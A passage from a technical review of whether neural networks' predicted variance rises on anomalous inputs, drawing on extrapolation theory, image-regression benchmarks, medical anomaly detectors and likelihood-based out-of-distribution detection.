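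Jordahn and colleagues compare Gaussian regression with classification. A smooth classifier has to pass through a probability of 50% between one class and the other, and it cannot move away from 50% abruptly, so its predictions in that region must be somewhat uncertain. In Gaussian regression, the variance is a separate output, so it can stay low everywhere even when both it and the mean are smooth.

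In representation collapse, the hidden layers discard differences between inputs that do not matter for the prediction. If an unfamiliar input differs from normal ones only in what the layers discard, the variance head receives the same features as it would for a normal input and outputs the same variance.

Even if the features do change, a linear variance head cannot raise the variance in every direction away from a region of feature space. The head computes log σ² = w·h + b, where h is the vector of features that reach the last layer, so if a change in h raises the log-variance, the opposite change lowers it by the same amount. Earlier layers are nonlinear and could turn opposite changes in the input into the same change in h, but training on normal data does not favor this.

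### Drift towards a constant

There is good evidence that the variance often rises on unfamiliar inputs, even though the preceding argument suggests it has little reason to. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to approach a constant. It was often close to the optimal constant, the output that gives the lowest average training loss when the network must ignore its input.

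For the Gaussian NLL, the optimal constant consists of the mean and variance of all the training values taken together. The law of total variance relates this overall variance to the noise at each input:

Var(y) = E[σ²(x)] + Var(μ(x))

In this formula, μ(x) and σ²(x) are the true mean and variance of y at input x. The first term is the average noise variance, and the second is the variance of the mean across inputs. The second term cannot be negative, so the overall variance is at least as large as the average noise variance. A full drift to the constant therefore raises the predicted variance on average, though it lowers any prediction that started above the constant.

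Suppose a machine spends half its time in a quiet state with variance 0.01 and half in a noisy state with variance 1.00, and both states have the same mean. The overall variance is 0.505. As inputs become less familiar, the predicted variance moves toward this constant, so it rises for inputs that resemble the quiet state and falls for inputs that resemble the noisy state. The predicted log-variance levels off at −0.68 however unfamiliar the input is, which is below the log-variance of 0 in ordinary noisy operation.

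This signal detects anomalies no better than chance. If every anomaly ends up at the constant, it scores above all the quiet points and below all the noisy ones, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The result changes if the means of the two states differ enough.

| Distance between the two means | Overall variance | Log-variance | Change from quiet state | Change from noisy state | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
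| 0 | 0.505 | −0.68 | +3.92 | −0.68 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.755 | −0.28 | +4.32 | −0.28 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.505 | 0.41 | +5.01 | +0.41 | 1.0 |

The predicted variance rises from every state only if the overall variance exceeds the noise variance of the noisiest state. Good forecasting models often meet this condition. If a slow-moving sensor has an overall standard deviation of 0.2 and the forecasts miss by about 0.01, the overall variance is about 400 times the variance of the forecast errors, and full drift would raise the log-variance by about 6.

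Kang and colleagues trained networks with the Gaussian NLL on handwritten digits and small photographs, then rotated the digits and added noise to the photographs. The predicted variance rose as the distortion grew. They point out that this rules out the explanation that the outputs simply get smaller on unfamiliar inputs. The argument works because their networks predict a standard deviation, which would fall if the outputs shrank. If a network outputs a log-variance that is negative on normal data, shrinkage towards zero would be enough to raise the variance.

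The team also used the Gaussian NLL on skin lesion images, with test patients from other countries, and on face photographs labelled with age, which they blurred. The predictions moved closer to the constant as the test images became easier to tell from the training images. The team measured this distance with a KL divergence that combines the mean and the variance. They averaged it over each set of images, so it does not measure how many individual images received a higher variance than normal ones.

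The team's explanation is, first, that training makes each layer's weights respond strongly to the narrow set of feature directions found in the training data. An unfamiliar input produces features that mostly lie outside these directions, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds. Second, the team found that in classifiers and in networks trained with squared error, the biases alone produce an output close to the optimal constant, the fixed output that minimizes training loss. Their theorems cover only classifiers with ReLU units and at most one bias, so the explanation is plausible but unproved for a variance head.

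Kang and colleagues found that not every shift moves predictions towards the constant. On the face photographs, blur moved the Gaussian predictions towards it, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over the image, moved them away. The noise strengthened the features and raised the predicted ages. The team suspects that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Images altered on purpose to fool a digit classifier also strengthened the features and moved the predictions away from the constant. In anomaly detection, a fault or attack that strengthens a pattern the network already uses may therefore cause no drift towards the constant.

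### Growth or decline along a straight line

The other explanation is based on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units computes a piecewise linear function. Far enough along a straight line away from the data, no unit switches on or off, so the output changes at a constant rate.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a network's predictions quickly approach a straight line as inputs move away from the origin. For two-layer networks trained with squared error, in the idealised case of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, they proved that the deviation from a straight line shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation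 in the predictions just outside the training range.

Xu and colleagues did not test a variance head or the Gaussian NLL. The argument from flat pieces applies to any output of a ReLU network, however, whatever loss it was trained with. If the network outputs the log-variance, then far enough from the data

log σ² ≈ a + βt, and so σ² ≈ exp(a) · exp(βt)

If the log-variance changes linearly with distance, the variance grows or decays exponentially. Over ten units of distance, a slope β of 0.5 increases the variance by a factor of 148, and a slope of −0.5 reduces it by the same factor.

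Training does not fix the sign of β. In small experiments in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), ReLU networks typically continued the trend they had learned near the edge of the data. A variance head learns that trend from the noise. If a pump vibrates less as it speeds up, a network may predict even less variance at a dangerous speed outside the training data.

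The toy problem of Detlefsen and colleagues can show how much the two accounts differ. Suppose one network has learned the true mean and variance exactly from 0 to 10 and extends both the mean and the log-variance linearly beyond that range. Suppose another falls back to the optimal constant, which for these data has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 16.8. The table compares the two networks five units outside the data on either side, excluding the noise in the new observation.

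| Account | x | True mean | Predicted mean | Predicted σ | Log-variance | Error in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −5 | −4.8 | 0.0 | 0.30 | −2.41 | 16 |
| Straight line | 15 | 9.8 | −50.1 | 4.95 | 3.20 | 12 |
| Constant | −5 | −4.8 | 0.8 | 4.10 | 2.82 | 1.4 |
| Constant | 15 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 4.10 | 2.82 | 2.2 |

On the training data, the true log-variance runs from −2.41 to 2.21. At x = −5, the straight-line network predicts the lowest log-variance in the normal range because the noise is level at that edge. At x = 15, its predicted log-variance rises above the normal range and is nearly right as an estimate of the noise, which has a true standard deviation of 4.51 there. But the predicted mean is off by 60. The predicted variance follows the trend in the noise and does not indicate the size of the error in the mean.

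The better anomaly score also depends on which account is right. If the network extrapolates in a straight line, the normalised residual easily detects both points and the log-variance detects only one. If the network falls back to the constant, the log-variance detects both, but the errors of 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations would hardly stand out among normal ones.

The network that Detlefsen and colleagues trained matched neither calculation, since its variance did not rise outside the data. It already underestimated the variance within the data, so the trend it showed at the edges may not have been the true one.

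### Which account fits which network

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, consider both accounts correct, but for different kinds of network. Drift to a constant applies to networks with high-dimensional inputs, bounded outputs (such as class probabilities), or normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. In an unnormalised regression network with few inputs and unbounded outputs, the output diverges instead.

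The output on unfamiliar inputs also depends on the type of unit. Rocha and colleagues fitted small networks to y = x² for x between −3 and 3 and tested them beyond that range. With GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is common in language models, the output grew without limit on both sides in 14 of 15 networks. A single GELU unit grows on one side and goes flat on the other, but a trained network usually contains units facing both ways. With sigmoid units, which are bounded, the output levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The optimal constant is 3, the average of x² over the training range, so an output can level off without returning to it.

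Normalisation has a similar effect. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer norm, which rescales the signals in one layer to a standard size, keeps the network's expected output bounded at any distance from the data. The proof again assumes infinite width and squared error, and it doesn't establish the level at which the output settles. A variance head with a layer norm should therefore avoid exponential growth and collapse, though it could still settle at a low variance.

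| Network | Log-variance far from the data | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU units, few inputs, no normalisation | Usually rises or falls without limit | The trend near the edge of the data |
| Sigmoid units | Levels off | The units still active far out |
| Any layer norm | Levels off | The training data and the design, with no fixed target |
| Deep network for images or text | Often approaches the log of the overall variance | The biases |

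The table applies results about other outputs to the log-variance, and experiments with the Gaussian NLL directly support only the last row. The table's boundaries are also less clear than they appear. Kang and colleagues compared networks with and without normalisation on digits and small photographs and found that the features weakened similarly in both, so normalisation does not seem necessary for the drift.

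An industrial plant monitor that takes three readings from each of 16 sensors has 48 inputs, far more than a toy problem and far fewer than an image. Physical limits keep each sensor within a range, so many anomalies will lie close to the training data, and a theory about inputs far from that data is of little use for them.

### A generator trained against a critic

Hammami and colleagues' generator differs even more from the networks that either theory describes. The bounded outputs of its quantum circuits give the log-variance a fixed minimum and maximum, so it cannot keep rising or falling in a straight line. Also, rotating a single quantum bit from its starting state by an angle θ gives an average measurement of cos θ, which repeats as θ grows, so an input that produces a very large angle can have the same effect as one that produces a small angle.

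The predicted variance could still drift to a constant in principle, but not to the same constant as under the Gaussian NLL. The overall variance of the data is optimal for the NLL, whereas this generator's two variance penalties push the variance toward a value set by the weight λ. A generator whose output did not depend on its input might also get a better score from the critic by spreading its samples over the whole range of normal readings, which would require a larger variance. Without knowing λ, one cannot tell which effect would be stronger, or whether the constant would exceed the variance predicted in normal operation.

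An adversarial loss may not teach the right variance even on the training data. *Deep Bayesian Inversion* (2018) used a conditional Wasserstein GAN, which generates samples suited to a given input, to reconstruct medical images. Each input came with only one example of a correct output, and the generator typically learned to ignore its random numbers and produce almost the same sample every time. The remedy was to give the critic several samples at once. Arandjelović, Shevchenko and Tzougas (2026) trained such a network for insurance risks and likewise warn, in *On the Approximation of Posterior Laws in Compound Loss Models*, that the critic may fail to detect a loss of variation when inputs rarely repeat.

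Hammami and colleagues trained on 300 averaged windows, so their inputs hardly repeated. Their KL term keeps the variance from vanishing, because its −log σ² part grows without limit as σ² approaches zero. The spikes in their scatter plot show that the variance depended on the input, whereas a generator that had stopped learning from the spread of the data would probably have predicted nearly the same variance for every input. None of this explains why the variance rose rather than fell during attacks.

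## Does the predicted variance rise on anomalies in experiments?

The predicted variance rose on anomalies in some experiments and stayed level or fell in others. It tended to rise when a disturbance made the inputs noisier, or when the quantity the model predicts moved outside its training range. It tended not to rise when the new inputs lay in a gap between familiar ones, or when the anomaly was a small patch in an otherwise ordinary image.

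Few researchers have looked at the predicted variance on its own. Most report how often the true values fell inside the predicted intervals, or how well the normalised residual detected anomalies. Both results depend on the residual as well as the variance. If fewer values fall inside the intervals, the errors have grown relative to the variance, but the variance itself may have risen, stayed the same or fallen.

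### A disturbed gyroscope

The predicted variance rose clearly in one experiment on spacecraft navigation. A gyroscope measures how fast a spacecraft turns, and small errors in its readings add up, in this experiment to about 29° in a typical run of just over three hours. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict the gyroscope's error so that the navigation software could subtract it. The network takes in one second of readings from the gyroscope and from two star trackers, which are cameras that determine orientation from the positions of stars. It outputs a correction and a log-variance for each of three axes. The training loss was the Gaussian NLL plus a weighted squared error.

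The data came from a simulator. After training, the team disturbed the sensor readings at three strengths. They added noise and vibration, gave the gyroscope a sudden offset and a slow drift, and sometimes froze the star trackers on their last value, for up to 15 seconds at the highest strength.

The log-variance rose with the strength of the disturbance, but its distributions for disturbed and undisturbed readings overlapped. The team did not report an AUROC, and a visible shift is compatible with a wide range of AUROCs. For example, two normal distributions with the same standard deviation overlap visibly whether their means are one or two standard deviations apart, but the AUROC is 0.76 in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

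The calibration also changed. On undisturbed readings, 63.8% of the residuals fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.8% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian, so the predicted variance was slightly too small. Under disturbance, the residuals shrank relative to the predicted standard deviation because the variance grew by more than the errors. The normalised residual would therefore have made many disturbed readings look more normal than undisturbed ones. It also couldn't be computed in flight because, unlike the log-variance, it requires the true rate of turning, which is known only in the simulator.

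De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues also measured how much the corrections from five networks disagreed. This disagreement separated the levels of disturbance with very little overlap, and the team consider it the better signal for fault detection.

It is unclear whether the disturbances were new to the networks. The team first write that they did not use the disturbed data in training, but later in the same section they say they retrained the five networks with the disturbances, keeping the target corrections unchanged. The abstract and conclusion mention only training on undisturbed data. If the networks did train on disturbed readings, they could have learned that such readings go with larger errors. The rise in predicted variance would then be ordinary learning about noise, and would not show how a variance head behaves on kinds of input not seen in training.

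The team also traced each output back to the inputs that influenced it. The log-variance depended mostly on the gyroscope, especially one of its axes, and the star trackers contributed almost nothing at any strength. A frozen star tracker would therefore probably leave the log-variance nearly unchanged, even though operators would want to know about the fault. The team report results by strength, not by type of fault, so they do not test this directly.

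### Where the variance rose and fell in image regression

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) presents a benchmark that allows a more direct count. It has eight datasets in which a network uses a small image to predict one number, such as the number of cells or the volume of a heart chamber. Extra variants of the two synthetic datasets bring the total to twelve test sets. For each, Gustafsson et al. trained networks with a variance head on the Gaussian NLL.

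They adjusted the prediction intervals on validation images from the same source as the training images until the intervals contained exactly 90% of the true values. They then measured coverage, the share of true values inside the intervals, on the test images.

They also tried withholding predictions when the variance exceeded a threshold, set so that 95% of the validation images stayed below it. The share of test images above the threshold therefore shows how well the predicted variance works as an alarm that goes off on 5% of familiar images. The last column gives the same share for the disagreement among five networks.

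| Dataset | New in the test images | Coverage | Variance above threshold | Disagreement above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Nothing | 90% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Cells-Tails | Counts below 50 or above 150 | 54% | 30.9% | 25.5% |
| Cells-Gap | Counts between 50 and 150 | 66% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| ChairAngle | Nothing | 90% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | Angles below 15° or above 75° | 62% | 7.6% | 22.8% |
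| ChairAngle-Gap | Angles between 30° and 60° | 69% | 1.9% | 22.9% |
| AssetWealth | Other African countries | 84% | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| VentricularVolume | Hearts at their fullest, not their emptiest | 73% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| BrainTumourPixels | Other patients, chosen at random | 87% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| SkinLesionPixels | Images from Australia, not Austria | 80% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | Tissue slides from another institution | 59% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
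| AerialBuildingPixels | Rural Austria, not American cities | 70% | 29.2% | 42.8% |

Coverage stayed at 90% without a shift and fell on all ten other sets, though only slightly for the brain tumours, where the shift was small. If the errors are Gaussian, a coverage of 54% means they were about 2.2 times as large as the intervals allowed for. Combining five of these networks raised coverage on most of the shifted sets, for example from 70% to 81% on the aerial images, but lowered it from 59% to 55% on the tissue slides.

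The predicted variance exceeded its threshold more often than usual on six of the ten shifted sets and less often on four. Even in the best case, it flagged fewer than a third of the test images.

On the synthetic sets, the predicted variance failed most clearly on new counts that lay between familiar ones. In Cells-Tails, about half the possible counts lie outside the training range. If the counts are spread evenly and 5% of the familiar images exceed the threshold, about 57% of the unfamiliar ones must exceed it to give the total of 30.9%. In Cells-Gap, about half the possible counts are also new, but they lie within the training range. Under the same assumptions, the familiar images alone would account for the entire 2.5% total, so the variance flagged almost none of the images in the gap. The same calculation for the chairs gives about 13% in the tails and none in the gap.

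This fits the idea that a variance head continues the trend it learned at the edge of the data. Beyond an end of the range, that trend can raise the predicted variance. Inside a gap, the head only has to connect two regions where it predicts low variance. If the variance grows with the number of cells, the flags in Cells-Tails may come mostly from crowded images rather than sparse ones, but Gustafsson and colleagues do not report results for the two ends separately.

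The team also fitted a density model to the features that feed the variance head, and it flagged 51% of the images in Cells-Gap, close to the share that was new. The features therefore contained the information needed to detect the gap, so representation collapse cannot explain why the variance stayed low there. The variance head did not turn the change in the features into a higher variance.

On the tissue slides, the predicted variance fell even though the errors grew. Only about one test image in 800 exceeded the variance threshold, compared with one validation image in 20. The variance head also did worse than intervals of one fixed width, covering 59% of the true values compared with 84%. The team could not explain this result. On the heart, skin and aerial images, where many more images than usual exceeded the threshold, the variance head did better than fixed-width intervals by 6 to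 13 percentage points.

A high variance was also an unreliable sign that the intervals would fail, because many failures were in images below the threshold. After the team discarded every image above it, coverage rose from 54% to 69% on Cells-Tails, but only from 73% to 75% on the hearts and from 70% to 73% on the aerial images.

The table also quantifies the advantage that De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues saw in disagreement. Disagreement flagged more images than the variance on eight of the ten shifted sets. The difference was largest for the chairs, and the two were nearly equal on the hearts and the skin lesions. Small differences in the table mean little because the results varied between training runs. For the aerial images, the share above the variance threshold had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

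### Lesions that leave the variance low

The shift affects whole images in all these datasets, but many anomalies are local, such as a shadow on a lung or one faulty sensor among dozens.

In *Abnormality Detection in Chest X-Ray Images Using Uncertainty Prediction Autoencoders*, Mao, Xue and colleagues (2020) built a detector on the observation that the predicted variance often stays low at such anomalies. They trained an autoencoder on 6,851 healthy chest X-rays, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. For each pixel, the network outputs a reconstructed brightness and a log-variance, and the training loss is the Gaussian NLL. An image's anomaly score is its average normalised residual.

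The predicted variance was high along the borders of normal regions, for example where lung meets rib cage. Brightness changes sharply there, so a reconstruction that is slightly blurred or displaced has large errors even in a healthy patient. The variance was low inside the lungs and often stayed low at a lesion.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to reconstruct the inside of a healthy lung well and so predicts a small variance there for any new image, with or without a lesion. The reconstruction also omits the lesion, because the network has learned to reconstruct only healthy lungs. A lesion therefore produces a large residual where the predicted variance is small.

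The network's design makes this plausible. The encoder compresses 4,096 pixels into 16 numbers, and the decoder computes both the reconstruction and the variance from them. A lesion can raise the variance only if it changes these numbers, and a small lesion may barely change them. But there is little direct evidence. The team illustrate the pattern with two healthy and two abnormal images and do not report the average variance inside and outside lesions.

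The detection results support them indirectly. On 1,000 healthy X-rays and 1,000 with cloudy areas in the lungs, the network's squared residual alone gave an AUROC of 0.68, about the same as an ordinary autoencoder. Dividing it by the variance improved the result greatly. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2022) rebuilt both models in *Dual-Distribution Discrepancy for Anomaly Detection in Chest X-Rays* and tested them on X-rays from the same collection. The ordinary autoencoder reached 0.669, and the residual divided by the variance reached 0.867. The variance output helped only when Mao and colleagues divided by it, so the gain comes from the score and not from a better reconstruction.

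An invented example shows why the division matters so much. Suppose that 400 border pixels have a typical residual of 0.2, the other 3,696 pixels have a typical residual of 0.05, and the network has learned these values as its standard deviations. In one image, a lesion raises the residual of 100 lung pixels from 0.05 to 0.2. A second image is healthy, but its squared residuals are 25% above normal along all its borders.

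| Change to an ordinary healthy image | Added to the sum of squared residuals | Added to the sum of normalised residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Borders 25% worse | 4.00 | 100 |
| Lesion, variance stays low | 3.75 | 1,500 |
| Lesion, variance rises to match the error | 3.75 | 0 |

Judged by squared residuals, the healthy image with the poor borders looks slightly more abnormal than the image with the lesion. Dividing by the variance makes the lesion count 15 times as much as the borders. The last row shows that the method works only if the variance does not rise as much as the error, which is the opposite of what an alarm based on rising log-variance needs.

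The log-variance alone would probably be a poor anomaly score for these images, though Mao and colleagues did not test this. It is highest along the borders of every X-ray, healthy or not, so its average over an image would mostly reflect how much border the image contains.

### How far the finding extends

Results vary more on other groups of images. *Dual-distribution discrepancy with self-supervised refinement for anomaly detection in medical images* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two autoencoders on five datasets. The normalised residual gave a higher AUROC on all five, by 11 to 20 percentage points on three sets of chest X-rays, 14 on brain scans and only 2 on photographs of the retina.

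*MedIAnomaly* (2024), a benchmark of thirty detection methods, covers seven datasets and averages each result over three training runs.

| Images | Anomaly | AUROC, ordinary autoencoder | AUROC, normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Cloudy areas in the lungs | 0.675 | 0.865 |
| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 14 kinds of abnormality | 0.564 | 0.769 |
| Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | Two kinds of tumour | 0.859 | 0.944 |
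| Brain scans (BraTS2021) | Tumours | 0.826 | 0.830 |
| Retina (LAG) | Glaucoma | 0.790 | 0.808 |
| Skin (ISIC2018) | Other kinds of skin lesion | 0.745 | 0.701 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon16) | Abnormal tissue | 0.368 | 0.606 |

The differences for glaucoma and the second set of brain scans are smaller than the spread between training runs, so they may be due to chance. The gain is clear on the X-rays, one set of brain scans and the tissue slides. On the slides, the ordinary autoencoder did worse than chance, which means it reconstructed abnormal tissue better than normal tissue.

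The division seems to have done harm only on skin lesions. Every skin image shows a lesion, and an anomaly is a lesion of a different kind, so it can fill much of the image instead of forming a small patch in a healthy one. An anomaly that large may change the compact code and raise the variance along with the error. This would explain the drop in performance, but *MedIAnomaly* does not report the variances, and the drop itself is uncertain because the spread between runs is 0.026.

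The benchmark also tested whether the methods could find the exact pixels of a brain tumour, measured by average precision, which is high if the highest-scoring pixels belong to tumours. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.332 and the normalised residual 0.222. Using each pixel's brightness as its score gave 0.630, because tumours are bright in this type of scan. Dividing by the variance therefore made the tumours harder to locate. The variance may have risen at the tumours, or it may have been so small in some normal regions that dividing by it made trivial errors there large. The published scores fit both explanations.

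*MedIAnomaly* ran the normalised-residual method with the network still in training mode, which limits how far these results apply to a live detector. In that mode, batch normalisation, a common type of layer, rescales each image's features using the averages of the images tested alongside it, so an image's score can depend on which other images are in the batch. An operator who judges one new reading at a time cannot reproduce those conditions.

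In their 2022 work, Cai and colleagues trained three autoencoders on healthy images, measured how much the three reconstructions of a pixel differed, and divided this disagreement by the predicted standard deviation. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 on the RSNA X-rays, compared with 0.694 for the undivided disagreement among three ordinary autoencoders. Disagreement alone was thus a much weaker signal for lesions than for the disturbed gyroscope, and it had to be divided by the predicted standard deviation to remove the false alarms at the borders.

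They argue that the training loss ensures high variance only in normal regions with large errors. But the loss never acts on lesions, so training does not guarantee low variance there. The low variance is an observation about these networks and images.

The design has stayed in use. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble Uncertainty for Enhanced Medical Anomaly Detection* (2024) builds a new ensemble method on it. *AUCp* (2026) proposes a way to choose among models without labelled anomalies, and includes the design among the models tested on chest X-rays.

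Chest X-rays can produce a strong uncertainty signal when the whole image is unfamiliar and the signal comes from something other than a variance head. The network in *CheXmask-U* (2025) marks organ outlines with a set of points, and its uncertainty is the spread of these points over repeated random draws. This spread separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.98 in one version and 0.93 in another.

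### Lesions that raise the uncertainty

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) provides a counterexample to the chest X-rays. To shorten a scan, the machine can record only part of the usual data, and a network then reconstructs the full image. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) adds two networks that take in the reconstructed image and predict a lower and an upper bound for every pixel, and it uses the distance between the bounds as the uncertainty.

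These networks predict quantiles, the values below which a given share of the true pixel values should fall, instead of a log-variance. The team then widened all the intervals between quantiles by one common factor, chosen using separate scans. For a Gaussian, an interval's width is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so it would rank pixels in the same order as the log-variance.

When the scanner recorded a quarter of the usual data, the interval width correlated with the actual error at 0.91 in brain scans and 0.80 in knee scans. The team had slightly blurred the width and error maps before comparing them. Without the blurring, the correlation for the brain was 0.39, so the method identifies unreliable areas much better than unreliable individual pixels.

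In several example scans, the uncertainty was higher at brain lesions and around the site of an earlier operation. When the team inserted an artificial bright lesion, unlike anything in the training data, the uncertainty rose markedly around it. Both the uncertainty and the error also rose when they changed which part of the data the scanner recorded. They propose that fast scans with uncertainty maps could be used to detect anomalies quickly.

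The uncertainty stayed low at a torn meniscus in a knee. The team attributes this to simple abnormalities being easy to reconstruct when they are common in the training data. When the scanner recorded half the data, the uncertainty was close to zero everywhere, including at lesions. The uncertainty therefore tracks the expected reconstruction error, and it highlights disease only where the disease is hard to reconstruct. The evidence on lesions consists of selected images, and the team did not compute an AUROC for distinguishing healthy scans from abnormal ones.

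The result may not apply to a variance head. The team also trained a single network to predict the size of the residual directly, which is closer to what a variance head learns. Its correlation with the error was 0.69 for the brain and only 0.24 for the knee. In one abnormal brain, the network predicted low uncertainty in the part of a lesion where the error was large. The smaller training set for the knee (973 scans, against 4,469 for the brain) is a more likely cause of the poor knee result than the team's explanation, which is that too few scans were used to adjust the intervals. That adjustment multiplies every width by the same number, so it cannot change a correlation.

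Differences in training data and architecture could explain why lesions raised the uncertainty in MRI but often not in chest X-rays. Mao and colleagues trained only on healthy patients, while the MRI networks' training data included some disease, so they could learn that unusual structures go with larger errors. The MRI networks are also U-Nets, which have direct links that carry fine detail from input to output, so a lesion in the reconstructed image can affect the bounds at that spot. The X-ray autoencoder had no such links, and detection got worse when Mao and colleagues added them. They suspect that the links kept the encoder from learning a compact description of normal images. *MedIAnomaly* points out that such links can also copy the anomaly into the reconstruction, which shrinks the residual.

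The uncertainty networks in the MRI study also depend on the image they receive. If the first network smooths a lesion away, the later ones receive an image with nothing unusual in it. Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for reconstructions that are wrong but look convincing.

The table lists these results alongside those from Kang and colleagues' experiments with the Gaussian NLL and Hammami and colleagues' plant study, both covered in earlier sections.

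| Study | Model | Shift or anomaly | Predicted variance | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues | Network that corrects a gyroscope | Noise, vibration, drift, frozen sensors | Rose, with overlap | Log-variance; disagreement |
| Kang and colleagues | Image networks | Rotated digits, noisy photographs | Rose with the distortion | None; average variance only |
| Hammami and colleagues | Forecasting GAN | Attacks on an industrial plant | Rose, according to one plot | Interval violation, then squared residual and critic |
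| Gustafsson and colleagues | Image regression | Values beyond the training range | Rose for some images | Variance threshold; coverage |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | Image regression | Values in a gap in the training range | Did not rise | Variance threshold; coverage |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | Image regression | Tissue slides from another institution | Exceeded the threshold less often | Variance threshold; coverage |
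| Mao and colleagues | Autoencoder | Lesions in chest X-rays | Often stayed low | Normalised residual |
| Cai and colleagues | Several autoencoders | Lesions in chest X-rays | Not reported separately | Disagreement divided by σ |
| Giannakopoulos and colleagues | MRI reconstruction with quantiles | Brain lesions, inserted lesion | Interval width rose in example scans | Interval width |

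## When does an anomaly get a low variance?

An anomaly can get a low predicted variance because it is easy to predict, because the model copies its input, or because training has driven all the variances towards zero. An anomaly can also look so much like normal data that the model's output does not change. A large residual can still reveal the anomaly, but if the model also predicts it accurately, no score built from the residual and the variance will detect it.

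### Foreign images that are simpler than the training data

Many generative models can compute the likelihood of an input, which is the probability density the model assigns to it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that low likelihood can fail badly as a sign of an anomaly, although it seems a natural one. They trained Glow, an invertible network that gives an exact likelihood, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also trained a model on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

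The table gives the average negative log-likelihood in bits per colour value, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with one constant value | 0.59 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.96 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.83 |

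Glow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than even its training images, which averaged 3.39 bits. A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give the photographs a higher likelihood.

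Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the data. Suppose that the foreign images and the training images have the same mean. If we ignore correlations between pixels, the foreign images' advantage in average log-likelihood is roughly

½ Σ cᵢ (vᵢ − uᵢ)

where vᵢ is the variance of colour value i in the foreign images, uᵢ is its variance in the training images, and cᵢ is the curvature of the model's log density in that direction. Around a peak the curvature is negative, so foreign images that vary less get a higher likelihood. Summed over all pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the house numbers, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The team also moved the pixels of both sets towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, and the likelihood rose as the formula predicts. The formula is only an approximation, and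 the team could work out its sign only for a simplified version of Glow.

A better model would not necessarily remove the problem. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average negative log-likelihood on data from a distribution Q into two parts:

average NLL = KL(Q ‖ model) + H(Q)

The first part is the KL divergence of Q from the model. The second is the entropy of Q, which measures how spread out Q is and does not depend on the model. A foreign dataset with low enough entropy gets a higher likelihood than normal data, even under a perfect model.

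A single Gaussian variable is enough to show this. Suppose normal data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned this exactly. (These figures include the constant that the report's NLL leaves out.)

| Data | KL divergence | Entropy | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Foreign, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Foreign, standard deviation 2 | 0.81 | 2.11 | 2.92 |

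The data with half the spread look more normal than the normal data. With one variable, the difference is small compared with the variation between readings, but it adds up over many variables. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If they were independent and each behaved as in the table, the total difference would be about 1,150, while the total for normal images would have a standard deviation of only 39. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often a foreign input gets a higher likelihood than a normal one. In this example, this would happen in at least 99.8% of random pairs.

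### From likelihood to predicted variance

None of these experiments measured a predicted variance. A link exists, however, for models that output a Gaussian mean and variance. In the Gaussian NLL, L = ½ (log σ² + e²/σ²), the normalised residual e²/σ² cannot be negative, so

log σ² ≤ 2L

If such a model gives a foreign input a low NLL, it must also have given it a low log-variance.

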